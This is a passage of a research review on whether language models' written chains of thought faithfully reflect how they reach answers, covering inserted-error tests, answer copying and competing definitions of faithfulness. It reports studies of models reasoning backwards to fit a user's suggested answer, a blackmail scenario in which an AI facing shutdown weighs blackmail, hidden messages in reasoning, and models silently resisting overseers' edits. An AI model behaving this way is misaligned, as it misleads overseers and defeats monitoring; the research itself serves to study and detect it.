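Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence of faithfulness. The drop shows that the direct answer depends on concepts also present after the chain, but a decorative chain could produce the same result. If a model ignores what it wrote and works out the answer from the question both times, we would expect many of the same features to appear and matter. The team ruled out the simplest version of this concern by showing that features for the answer letters A to D contributed almost nothing. They also found that some influential features matched nothing in the written reasoning.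 They inserted no errors, so the results don't show how a model responds to one.

In an earlier experiment, Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved features in the opposite direction, taking a small set from runs with a chain of thought and putting them into runs without one. On GSM8K, this made the right answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Features that arise during reasoning can therefore help a larger model answer correctly, at least when experimenters supply them.

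### Tracing where a written step came from

Circuit tracing follows features from layer to layer to reconstruct how a model produced a particular token. In 2025, researchers used it to distinguish real calculation from reasoning constructed backwards from an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. The trace showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get a value that fit that answer. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the model away from 0.8.

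When the researchers varied the user's suggestion, the chain of thought ended at the suggested answer each time. On a similar problem with the square root of 64, which the model could work out, it wrote 8 whatever the user suggested. So a written step derived from the answer can look as much like calculation as one that led to it.

A model that already expects a particular total could also produce the detour "252 + 500 − 325" in GPT-OSS-20B's continuations. The model might get the 325 from that total or from comparing the 500 with the 175 in the question. The text is the same in both cases, but tracing the model's internal computation might show which one occurred.

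Tracing is hard to apply widely because, as Jia and Mu describe it, it is labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. The traces are also incomplete, so the model may have done a calculation that doesn't appear in them. In particular, this form of tracing doesn't explain why attention goes to one token rather than another, which seems to be what changes when GPT-OSS-20B processes an edited number.

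## How the choice and placement of the error affect the result

The result of an inserted-error test depends on the edit as well as the model. In Kang and colleagues' addition problems, changing both copies of a number had a far larger effect than changing one. Experimenters also decide how wrong to make the step, whether to keep the text after it, and how to obtain the final answer. These decisions can affect whether the answer changes, even if the model's ordinary reasoning is the same.

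### Errors that lead nowhere

An unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model ignored the error if following the error would have produced the same answer. This is most likely when there are few possible answers. For example, Jia and Mu corrupted a step about "not True", but the answer was False whether or not the model followed that step. Yee and colleagues ruled out such matches by checking each error by hand.

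The rest of the text can also make an error harmless. Suppose an experimenter corrupts the first line of the pens solution but keeps the second:

- 12 × 7 = 94
- 84 − 30 = 54

A model can now answer 54 by copying the end of the second line, without having to notice the 94 or go back to the question. Lanham and colleagues prevented this by deleting everything after the mistake. Other experimenters keep the later text, which can greatly affect the result.

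### Copying the last line

In Garcia's GSM8K experiment, each worked solution ended with an answer line such as "The answer is 54". Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time by swapping arithmetic operators and adding 1 to numbers, then repeated the test with a filler sentence in place of the answer line. These are Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracies on 100 problems with the answer line and 300 without it.

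| Part corrupted | With answer line | Without answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the answer line was included, but by only 4 points without it. A researcher who ran only the test with the answer line might conclude that the model relies on its last reasoning steps and ignores the others, when it was mostly copying the answer.

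However, this doesn't show that the last calculations are unimportant. The last third of a four-step solution is only one or two steps long, and one of those is the answer line, so excluding that line leaves at most one step to corrupt.

Garcia also combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
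|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

In the second row, the models almost never changed their answers even though the reasoning was wrong. They could copy the last line, so the unchanged answers are evidence of neither good error correction nor unfaithful reasoning.

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, but the effect of the reasoning depends on whether that line is right. Correct reasoning adds at most 5 points of accuracy when the line is right, but when the line is wrong it adds 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one. The models can evidently use the reasoning, and a correct answer line hides most of its influence, just as a correct instruction hid much of the influence of the robot's chain of thought.

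Larger models were less likely to copy a wrong last line that contradicted correct reasoning. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters copied it 47–100% of the time, and three models with about 14 billion copied it 6%, 30% and 48% of the time. The prompt's wording explains some of this variation, since Qwen 2.5-7B copied the line 100% of the time with one wording and 59% with another. With the second wording, the rate fell to 6% for Qwen 2.5-14B and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B.

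The largest model could not answer 70 of the problems from the question alone. On those problems, it still gave the right answer 93% of the time when the last line of the reasoning was wrong. This is evidence that it used the reasoning, because the correct steps were its only obvious source of help.

Further experiments tested why the smaller models copied the wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question, so the model was not just repeating any answer in the prompt. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, is not the only cause of the copying, because the version of the model without this training followed the wrong answer 90% of the time. Qwen 2.5-3B also copied wrong answers placed after its own reasoning, at about the same rate as after the supplied solutions.

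A model that copies the answer from a finished chain of thought may still have needed the steps to write that chain. Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B as it wrote its own solutions and asked for an immediate answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after a complete solution, so the answer was rarely available at the start. Corrupting a finished chain tests how the model reads it, which may differ from how the model used each step while writing.

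### Garcia's protocol

Garcia proposes three requirements for experiments that corrupt reasoning:

1. Run the question-only control, to check that the chain improves accuracy.
2. Record where the chain states its final answer. If this is always the same place, repeat the experiment without the answer statement.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If removing the answer line changes which part of the chain is most sensitive, the original result probably reflected copying. The protocol would miss some kinds of copying, because a later line may repeat an intermediate value such as 84, which lets the model avoid an error without taking the final answer from the text. The protocol also can't show whether a model silently corrected an error.

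Garcia presents the GSM8K experiment as a replication of the 2023 method, but that method removed all text after the mistake, so the model could not copy an answer from a later line. The model could still copy an answer from an earlier sentence, or a wrong one from the corrupted sentence if that sentence was the conclusion.

### Altered results in reasoning models

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found similar copying in reasoning models. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for a math problem, changed digits in the results but left the steps alone, and put the altered text in a new prompt under the words "Below is your previous thought". The model could then solve the problem again.

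In one case, DeepSeek-R1 multiplied two large numbers correctly up to the last addition. It then wrote the total as 159,973,389,714,262, which matched the altered result, instead of the correct 159,973,388,714,262. It had apparently copied the altered total and presented it as the result of its own calculation.

If the experimenters change n digits and the model copies m of them, the score is

n / (2n − m)

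The score is 0.5 if the model copies none of the inserted errors and 1 if it copies them all. On word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67, equivalent to copying the changed digit a third of the time, and o3-mini scored 0.5. There were only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 answered just three of them.

The models were more likely to reject the result when more digits were wrong, which fits Yee and colleagues' finding about larger errors. Rechecking may also have helped them reject it. DeepSeek-R1 spent 14–18 seconds on the three word problems it answered with the altered reasoning and 74–150 seconds on them without it. The more resistant o3-mini took longer with the altered reasoning than without it.

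These models were the leading reasoning systems of early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 is about twenty times the size of the Qwen model that almost never followed a wrong last line, so size alone doesn't prevent copying. But a single wrong digit in a 15-digit product is hard to notice, and checking the product takes much more work than reading the answer to a grade-school problem from correct steps.

### Why late errors can seem more important

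In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied the position of the error using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on matching brackets, logic puzzles about invented creatures, and GSM8K. They corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell.

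Let M be the score the model gives the first token of the right answer, minus the highest score it gives any other token. Then

loss = 100 × (M_original − M_corrupted) / |M_original|

When the model originally prefers the right answer, a loss of 0 means the edit made no difference, and a loss above 100 means the model now prefers another token. The paper also divides each M by a constant for the model, which cancels out.

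On GSM8K, the loss peaked at the fifth or sixth of eight steps. Ye and colleagues call this peak the "reasoning horizon" and place it 70–85% of the way through the chain, although their individual results range from 63% to 100%. They suggest that people could safely cut the steps after it. On the logic puzzles, the loss peaked at the last step for two of the three models, so there were no later steps to cut.

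Answer placement could explain the pattern on GSM8K. Suppose the model ends the pens solution with a sentence that repeats the 54. If the experimenters corrupt the first line and delete the rest, the text contains no final answer to copy, and the model may become unsure. If they change "84 − 30 = 54" to "84 − 30 = 64", the model can copy a wrong answer, so its preference for 54 should fall further. If they corrupt only the closing sentence, the correct 54 is still in the line above. The drop in preference would then be largest at the step that first states the answer and smaller afterwards, even if every calculation had mattered while the model was writing.

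Ye and colleagues did not vary where the answer appeared, so this explanation is untested. They acknowledge that a late step may have little effect because the earlier steps were already enough.

Some of the errors inserted into Gemma's reasoning on the logic puzzles may have supported the right answer. This could explain why corrupting a step made the model more confident in that answer, with an average loss of −52. Ye and colleagues instead take the result to mean that the written reasoning was a distraction from an answer the model already had. In one sample problem, Sam is a zumpus, and the question is whether Sam is a wumpus. The right answer is False. A sample corruption from the same task changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". In Sam's problem, that false statement would prove the right answer. The paper does not show whether such combinations occurred in the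 experiment.

Experiments disagree about which position matters most, partly because their designs differ.

| Experiment | Text after the error | How the model answers | Most harmful position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu | Deleted | After writing a continuation | Early |
| Garcia, GSM8K with answer line | Kept | After reading the whole chain | Last third |
| Garcia, synthetic problems without answer line | Kept | After reading the whole chain | First third |
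| Ye and colleagues, GSM8K | Deleted | Immediately | Fifth or sixth of eight steps |

In the synthetic problems, the first steps defined the quantities that all the later steps used, and no later step restated the answer. An early error therefore left the model with little correct information to rely on.

### Continue, answer at once or start again

If the model can continue freely after the edit, as in Jia and Mu's experiment, its answer depends both on how it used the wrong value and on how well it recovered from it.

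A fixed cue, such as Zhao and colleagues' "The final result is", prevents the model from correcting the error in writing before it answers. The cue may also come before the model has worked out an answer.

Ye and colleagues read only the first token of the answer, which can miss a change. If a model processes numbers one digit at a time, 54 and 58 start with the same token, so a model that switched from one to the other might appear to have kept its answer.

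The wording around a fixed cue also affects the result. When Garcia replaced the answer line with each of three neutral sentences, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B was 61%, 70% or 75%. Another filler sentence made Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers, and scoring these as wrong would measure a formatting problem.

When the model answers in a new turn, as in Cui and colleagues' experiment, it can solve the whole problem again, with the edited reasoning as one source among others. If it answers 54, it may have ignored that reasoning, checked it or started from scratch. These experiments used different models and errors, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of how the answer is obtained.

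### Text the model would not have written

A capable model would almost never write "12 × 7 = 94" on its own, so its response when someone inserts that line may reveal little about its ordinary reasoning. Researchers call text *off-policy* if the model would be unlikely to write it in that context, and *on-policy* if it plausibly would.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared the effects of inserting off-policy and on-policy sentences. Their main experiments used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They inserted sentences that might deter the model from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write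 many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning, a method called resampling.

The off-policy sentences usually had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. This table shows how often the text immediately after the insertion did not respond to it.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Math problems |
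|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

On math problems, the pattern reversed, and models ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in math depend less on context. Their results therefore don't support a general rule that models ignore artificial edits, especially in math, which most inserted-error tests use.

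A language model works only from the text in its context, so a handwritten sentence has the same effect as an identical sentence that the model wrote itself. Resampling helps because it supplies sentences that fit the surrounding text. But it is hard to use on easy problems, where an experimenter might need a huge number of samples to find one natural mistake. Natural mistakes are common on harder problems, but the model may be unable to correct them.

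### When the missing step comes back

A model may also restore a step that an experimenter removed. If someone replaces "12 × 7 = 84" with an unrelated remark, the model might write the 84 in its next line and use it there. The answer then stays the same because the model has restored the number the answer depends on.

Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score, which counts how many times the content of a removed sentence comes back. They remove a sentence and have the model continue. If a similar sentence appears later, they resample from that point, and they repeat this until none appears. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, while plans were harder to remove.

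They then estimated the effect of each sentence S on the distribution of final outcomes A:

effect = D_KL( p(A | no sentence like S from that point on) ‖ p(A | S present) )

When they only prevented the sentence from returning immediately, all types of sentences seemed about equally important. When they kept its content out of the rest of the chain, plans had a larger effect than other types, and self-preservation statements had almost none.

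The same approach could show that a model relies on a calculation it keeps restoring. However, in the continuations selected because they never mention 84, the model may also have tried a different method or become confused, so the missing 84 may not be the only cause of a changed answer.

### When a model suspects an edit

A model may also notice that someone has edited its chain of thought. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, using four large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They edited half of the chains by deleting or paraphrasing steps, inserting an irrelevant step, or substituting another model's reasoning.

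The models mostly did only slightly better than chance at telling edited chains from unedited ones, even when warned that their reasoning might have been edited. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. They detected edits to other models' reasoning about as well as edits to their own, which suggests that they noticed oddities in the text rather than recognizing their own style.

When Napa and colleagues told models that a step had been inserted, the models found an irrelevant step 42.5–89.5% of the time on a set of exam questions. They located paraphrases and deletions less than 10% of the time. None of the edits was an arithmetic error, so these results don't measure how often models notice a line such as "12 × 7 = 94". A model may also respond to an error without concluding that someone inserted it.

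Some commercial models are better at detecting edits. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied prefilling, in which an experimenter writes part of a model's output. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie and blockbuster games, then inserted text favouring the option the model normally rejected. When the inserted text looked like the model's thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35% of the insertions when asked later, and never labelled its own text as inserted. It returned to its usual preference 49% of the time.

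Detecting the insertion and resisting it were only loosely connected. In 25% of cases, Claude resisted the inserted text without identifying it as foreign, and in 11% it identified the text as foreign but went along with it. A mismatch in style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preference mainly affected resistance. When the experimenters warned models about possible insertions, detection and resistance both became more common, but so did false alarms.

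A model that returns to its preference, like one that returns to 54, may distrust the inserted text, or it may just have a strong tendency towards its usual answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. The version with inserted thinking was also imperfect for commercial models because it put the thinking in the visible response instead of the hidden reasoning.

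If a model does distrust edited text, the inserted-error test partly measures suspicion. Let t be the chance that the model rejects the text because it looks foreign, whether or not it notices the error. Ignoring redundant routes, the rate of changed answers becomes

c(1 − k)(1 − t)

where c is still the share of cases in which the model uses the step, and k the chance that it catches the error. With invented numbers, suppose a model always uses the step and never checks the arithmetic, but rejects 40% of edited chains. It would follow 60% of errors, exactly like a model that trusts every chain but uses only 60% of its steps.

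Even an accidental clue could raise t. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a software tool added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude cited the tags as a reason to think it hadn't written those messages. Models rarely mention such suspicions unless asked, so their silence doesn't show that an edit went unnoticed. An experimenter could test for this effect by inserting the same error in the model's usual style and in a different one, then comparing how often the model follows each version.

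## Does a silent correction count as unfaithful?

Suppose an experimenter could prove that a model read the inserted "12 × 7 = 94", internally computed the correct product, 84, and answered 54 without mentioning the mistake. Researchers would still disagree about whether its reasoning was faithful, because they use "faithful" in at least four senses.

### Four senses of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg call a text faithful if it accurately describes the process behind the answer, and Lanham and colleagues adopted this definition. Barez and colleagues are more precise and require the text to be a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified causal model that includes every important factor and relates those factors correctly. A chain of thought can meet this standard without mentioning every internal operation.

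In the second sense, a chain is faithful if the answer depends on it. Testing for this dependence began as a way to gather evidence about faithfulness in the first sense. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes to look for post-hoc reasoning because they saw "no strong reason to believe" that such reasoning would be faithful. Their wording leaves open the possibility that some post-hoc reasoning is faithful.

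The third sense is that the text is a valid argument for the answer. Yee and colleagues' labels come close to this, since their annotators judged only what the model wrote. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) combines this sense with the first. It counts a chain as unfaithful if the model constructed it to justify a predetermined answer, or if the chain has gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps that break its connection to the question or the answer.

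The fourth sense concerns what a reader can learn from the chain. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* calls a chain unfaithful if the model leaves out information relevant to its final decision. However, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor looking for misbehaviour can benefit from a chain that reveals some sign of malicious intent, even if much else is missing.

The table applies these senses to an edited run where the text contains "12 × 7 = 94" followed by "84 − 30 = 54". Every column has the same text but a different computation behind it.

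| Sense | Decorative step | Silent correction | Redundant routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text represents the process | No: the model never used the 94 | Partly: the repair is missing | Partly: the route that gave 84 is missing |
| The answer depends on the step | No: the step has no effect | No: the repair cancels its effect | No: another route gives 54 anyway |
| The text is a valid argument | No: 94 contradicts 84 | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
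| A monitor can learn what it needs | Hardly: the step reveals nothing about the source of the 54 | Mostly: only the repair is hidden | Partly: the hidden route may matter |

In the second row, "depends" has the meaning it has in the inserted-error test, that changing the step changes the answer.

### The case that it is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues illustrated silent correction in the original 2025 version of their paper with a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter, 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the model must have got the 13 from a computation it didn't write down. The solution shows no sign of the correction.

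The 2025 version described this as a violation of soundness, which requires reasoning to follow the appropriate standards, such as those of logic. The November 2026 version adds violations of completeness and causal relevance. Completeness requires the text to disclose every critical cause of the answer. A step lacks causal relevance if someone can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer. Barez and colleagues add that the conclusion may still depend on the faulty reasoning, because calculating the hypotenuse is a step toward finding the perimeter even if the number is wrong.

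The objection about soundness is weak for an inserted error. The text becomes unsound as soon as the experimenter writes "12 × 7 = 94", whatever the model does next. A model that follows the error to 64 also has an unsound chain, yet it passes the test. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model may reason badly and a faithful chain would then show that bad reasoning. This fits poorly with their statement that their criteria are jointly necessary.

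Their definition of causal relevance uses the inserted-error test as its criterion, so it shares the test's weakness of missing causes that have a backup, such as the trainee assassin's shot.

The objection about completeness is much stronger. If the model computed 84 afresh, the text leaves out a computation that helped produce the answer, regardless of who wrote the 94.

Researchers disagree about whether a missing step makes a chain of thought unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava argue that it often doesn't, because a model's computation is spread across many components at once and any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. In each of their main tests, which used hints that changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the resulting chains didn't mention the hint. A common metric counts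 such chains as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava then sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several hint-following chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance reached almost 90% with 16 chains for a small Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. More samples barely raised the chance when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. They conclude that many chains that omit a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But users normally see only one chain, so a mention in another doesn't inform them.

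If a model sometimes continues an edited chain with "84, not 94" and sometimes with just "84", the silent correction may be an abbreviation of the explicit one. If the model never mentions the error, that explanation is less likely.

### The reply: good reasoners don't follow planted mistakes

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) compares the inserted-error test to a strange psychology experiment. The experimenter asks what language people mostly speak in Paris, then uses a machine to control the subject's voice. The subject hears themselves say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most commonly spoken in Paris is... The machine then switches off, and the subject chooses the last word.

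The subject can stay consistent by answering "Italian", which is false, or contradict everything they have just said by answering "French", which is true. An honest person would presumably choose "French", and the experimenter would record them as unfaithful. A model in this position can pass the test only by giving an answer it could identify as false, so nostalgebraist doubts that passing is desirable.

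The essay also argues that passing the test would not be enough to show faithfulness. A model could hide a second message in the wording of its reasoning and use that message to reach its answer, while the text appears to give a different reason. The answer would depend entirely on the text, but a reader would misunderstand why the model gave it.

Another of the essay's arguments compares recovery from an edit to the backups that take over inside a network when researchers disable a component. Researchers treat this self-repair as a nuisance for their experiments, not as evidence that the component was deceptive, and nostalgebraist thinks that edited text deserves the same treatment. (The author later withdrew the essay's account of a different experiment, on biased prompts, but kept its conclusions.)

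This is a convincing objection to scoring rules that reward a model for answering 64, but it doesn't answer the complaint about completeness, which is about the model's silence rather than its answer. The subject in the Paris story controls only one word and has no chance to add "sorry, that was wrong". In the 2023 experiment, the model wrote the rest of its reasoning after the mistake, so it usually had that chance. An explicit correction would satisfy both sides, because the model would reach the right answer and the text would show how.

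The Paris question is also easy enough to answer without any reasoning. A decorative step, one the model didn't use to reach its answer, therefore explains the example better than a silent correction by a model that normally uses its steps.

People leave things out of their explanations too, and nostalgebraist asks why we should expect more from language models. Barez and colleagues give three reasons:

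- In critical fields, people can check a person's account against other evidence, such as official documents, but they often use chains of thought without such checks.
- Training can teach a model to keep an objective out of its written reasoning, whereas people don't normally receive such training.
- Researchers may inspect a model's internal values, but law and morality limit how far they may inspect a person's thoughts.

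These are good reasons to worry about hidden objectives, but much weaker reasons to worry about a model that corrects a multiplication error without mentioning it.

### The edited run and the ordinary run

In the edited run, the model reads the inserted 94 and corrects it without mentioning the correction in the text. In an unedited run, the model writes 84 and may then use it as written. If the model makes corrections only when something is wrong, the unedited text has no correction to leave out. A silent correction therefore shows that the edited text is incomplete, but not that the unedited text is.

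The triangle example is different because the model made the mistake itself, and the gap is in text that a user would read. The 2025 version of Barez and colleagues' paper blurs this difference. It cites both Lanham and colleagues and Arcuschin and colleagues for cases where "models make errors in intermediate reasoning steps" but still answer correctly, although in Lanham and colleagues' test the experimenters had the errors inserted. The 2026 version uses more neutral wording but still cites the two papers together. It also calls it an open challenge to separate the effect of off-policy text from the causal role of a step.

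If the model's answer depended partly on unwritten checks in every run, the unedited text would be incomplete too, but a silent correction after an edit doesn't show that this happens. Kang and colleagues also found in their addition experiments that an edit can change how much a model relies on a step, so an edited run may not show how the model behaves in an ordinary one.

Following an inserted error is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. If a model answers 64, the inserted 94 very probably influenced it, but something the text never gives as a reason may have influenced it too, as the patient's sex did in the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied.

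### How recent definitions treat silent correction

Jia and colleagues require three properties of a faithful chain C, where P is the prompt and A the answer:

sufficiency: H(A | C) is low

completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

necessity: A depends causally on C

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain. I(P; A | C) is how much the prompt would reduce that uncertainty.

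If the first two properties describe the runs a model normally produces, a repair that happens only after an artificial edit hardly affects them. Jia and colleagues explain the third property as the answer changing when someone perturbs the chain, so a repair can affect it. If the perturbation is an inserted error, a model that repairs every error fails, even if it always takes its answer from the chain. But they measure the property by blocking the model's access to the chain, and a model that can fix one bad line but can't work without the chain would pass. Whether a silent correction counts as unfaithful by this property therefore depends on how the chain is perturbed.

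*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a criterion in which the experimenter changes a factor in the question that the chain presented as decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as the chain implies. The chain itself isn't edited. For example, if the model's chain multiplies the number of boxes by 7 pens per box and subtracts the 30 pens sold, changing the question to 13 boxes should give 13 × 7 − 30 = 61. A model that silently corrects errors can easily meet this criterion. So can a model whose chain doesn't affect its answer but accurately describes its internal calculation.

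Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare what a model uses with what its text presents as support. Another language model first identifies the support for each step, which is a smallest set of earlier steps that, with the question, is enough to derive it. They then measure how the model's predictions for that step change as they remove earlier text:

D₁ = Σ D_KL( p(· | question, all earlier steps) ‖ p(· | question, support) )

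D₂ = Σ D_KL( p(· | question, support) ‖ p(· | question) )

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

The sums run over the step's tokens, and each prediction also uses the step's earlier tokens. D₁ is the dependence on earlier text that the support doesn't explain, and D₂ is the dependence on the support itself. The ratio for a whole chain uses the totals of D₁ and D₂ over all the steps and the final answer.

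Liu and colleagues score the chain that the model wrote, so a model isn't penalized for being able to repair an inserted error. But every term includes the question. If the question alone is enough for the model to predict 54, removing the steps doesn't change that prediction, and the final answer adds almost nothing to either D₁ or D₂. The score therefore can't show that the chain played no part in that answer, or that the model could also have reached it from the question alone.

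The score gives an odd result when a model silently corrects its own mistake. Suppose it writes "12 × 7 = 94" and then "84 − 30 = 54", and the second line needs only the question as support. There are no supporting steps to remove, so D₂ = 0. If the wrong line affected the model's predictions for the second line, D₁ is positive and the second line is scored as 100% unfaithful. If the model ignored the wrong line, D₁ is also zero and the second line adds nothing to the total. A model that noticed the error and overcame it could therefore score worse than one that never used the wrong line. Any later line that needs only the question would also get 100% if earlier steps influenced it, whether or not it corrects a mistake.

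To test the score, Liu and colleagues gave models private information and told them not to acknowledge it. When they gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model the final answer, the unfaithfulness of its answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that require combining several facts. When they gave it intermediate goals instead, the unfaithfulness of the whole chain rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the fact-combining questions, but by only about one percentage point on two sets of math problems. The score rose as expected, but it is a ratio, so it can also rise because the model depends less on the supporting steps. Unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answers were right, so the score isn't simply a measure of competence.

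### What this means for people who read reasoning

Which sense of faithfulness to use depends partly on what the reader needs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that three kinds of considerations can justify a choice: what the explanation is meant to explain, what rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. Its main example is the notice a bank sends when it refuses credit. For chains of thought, a teacher may mainly want a valid argument, while someone overseeing a model needs to know what influenced its decision.

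A decorative chain of thought can be a serious problem for an overseer because it may be coherent and still contain little information about how the model reached its answer. It is informative only if it happens to match what the model did internally, and the overseer can't establish that from the text alone.

A silently corrected chain is usually more useful than one that rationalizes a biased answer. Someone who reads "12 × 7 = 94" and then "84 − 30 = 54" can learn the method and see that the model subtracted 30 from 84. Only the source of the 84 is missing, and the mismatch between 94 and 84 shows where to look. Barez and colleagues call silently corrected reasoning "partially useful" because the answer is right even if the written route to it is wrong, but they call chains that rationalize a biased answer "actively misleading". They also note that a reader can find silent corrections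 by looking for inconsistent steps, without access to the model's internals.

The amount of reasoning that a model can leave out also matters. In a comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post about models that used hints without mentioning them, one reader argued that these models hid very little reasoning, whereas a model would probably have to write down a difficult plan. Recomputing 12 × 7 is also a small task, so correcting it silently is weak evidence that a model could hide a long plan. But small omissions can still matter, as they did in Bürger and colleagues' diagnoses.

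Silent correction is more worrying if the inserted text was right and the model was wrong. An overseer might add a sentence to a model's reasoning to steer it away from a harmful action, and the model might return to its original plan without comment. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail usually had little effect. The ability to recover from a bad edit may also help a model resist a good one, and if the model resists silently, the overseer may not find out until it acts.

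## Combining tests to tell the explanations apart

Barez and colleagues match each kind of unfaithful reasoning with a test that detects it, such as inserting hints to detect answers that come from a bias. One test is not enough to explain why an answer stays the same after an error is inserted, because each available test can give the same result under at least two of the three explanations. But the explanations predict different patterns across several tests, so an experimenter can narrow them down by running the tests on the same model and the same questions.

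### The design

The experiment uses two sets of problems. One has small numbers, like the original pens problem, and the other has numbers too large for the model to multiply without writing anything down. An example of the second is 147 boxes of 38 pens with 1,259 sold, where the product is 5,586 and the answer is 4,327. In both sets, the chain of thought starts with the product. The experimenter keeps or edits that line, deletes everything after it, and usually lets the model continue freely.

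For the small numbers, the eight conditions are:

- Question only: the model has to answer immediately, with no chain.
- Intact chain: the model continues from "12 × 7 = 84".
- Subtle error: the line becomes "12 × 7 = 85", which leads to 55.
- Obvious error: the line becomes "12 × 7 = 185", which leads to 155.
- Consistent error: the chain continues with "The shop starts with 85 pens", so the wrong number appears twice. It stops before the subtraction, which leaves no final answer to copy.
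- Changed question: the question now has 8 pens per box, but the chain still has "12 × 7 = 84". Following the chain gives 54, and working from the question gives 66.
- Resampled error: the experimenter samples the first line repeatedly until the model writes a wrong product itself.
- Frozen attention: the text contains the subtle error, but the attention weights come from unedited runs. The experimenter reads only the next number, because weights recorded from one text don't fit a freely written one.

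The inserted lines should look like the model's own writing. Von Recum and colleagues, for example, had a model write the wrong steps and told it to match the structure and style of the earlier steps. The experimenter should also count how often the model gives the answer that the error implies, since an edit can change an answer just by disrupting the model.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the prediction if one explanation were true in every case. The last column marks the explanations that the condition can't separate.

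| Condition | Decorative step | Silent correction | Redundant routes | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Right, because the answer never came from the step | Right or wrong, because a repair may need more writing | Right, because one route doesn't need the text | Decorative and redundant |
| Intact chain | 54, worked out from the question | 54, because the step is right and needs no repair | 54, because both routes agree | All three |
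| Subtle error | 54, because nothing uses the 85 | Mostly 54, but 55 when the check misses the error | Mostly 54, but 55 when the written number prevails | All three if nearly every answer is 54; silent and redundant if some are 55 |
| Obvious error | Right as often as after the subtle error, because the size of an unused number can't matter | Right more often, because the error is easier to detect | Right at least as often, because an absurd number may prevail less | Silent and redundant |
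| Consistent error | Right as often as after a single error, because nothing uses either copy | Right less often, because the second 85 seems to confirm the first | Right less often if the second copy gives the text more weight; otherwise about as often | Redundant matches silent in the first case and decorative in the second |
| Changed question | 66, because the model works from the new question | 66 if the check includes the question; 54 if it covers only the arithmetic, which is right | 66 or 54, depending on which route prevails | All three if the answer is 66; silent and redundant if it is 54 |
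| Resampled error | Right as often as after a hand edit, because nothing uses the number | Right less often if the model tends to miss its own errors | Right, unless both routes make the same mistake | Decorative and redundant if the other route is sound |
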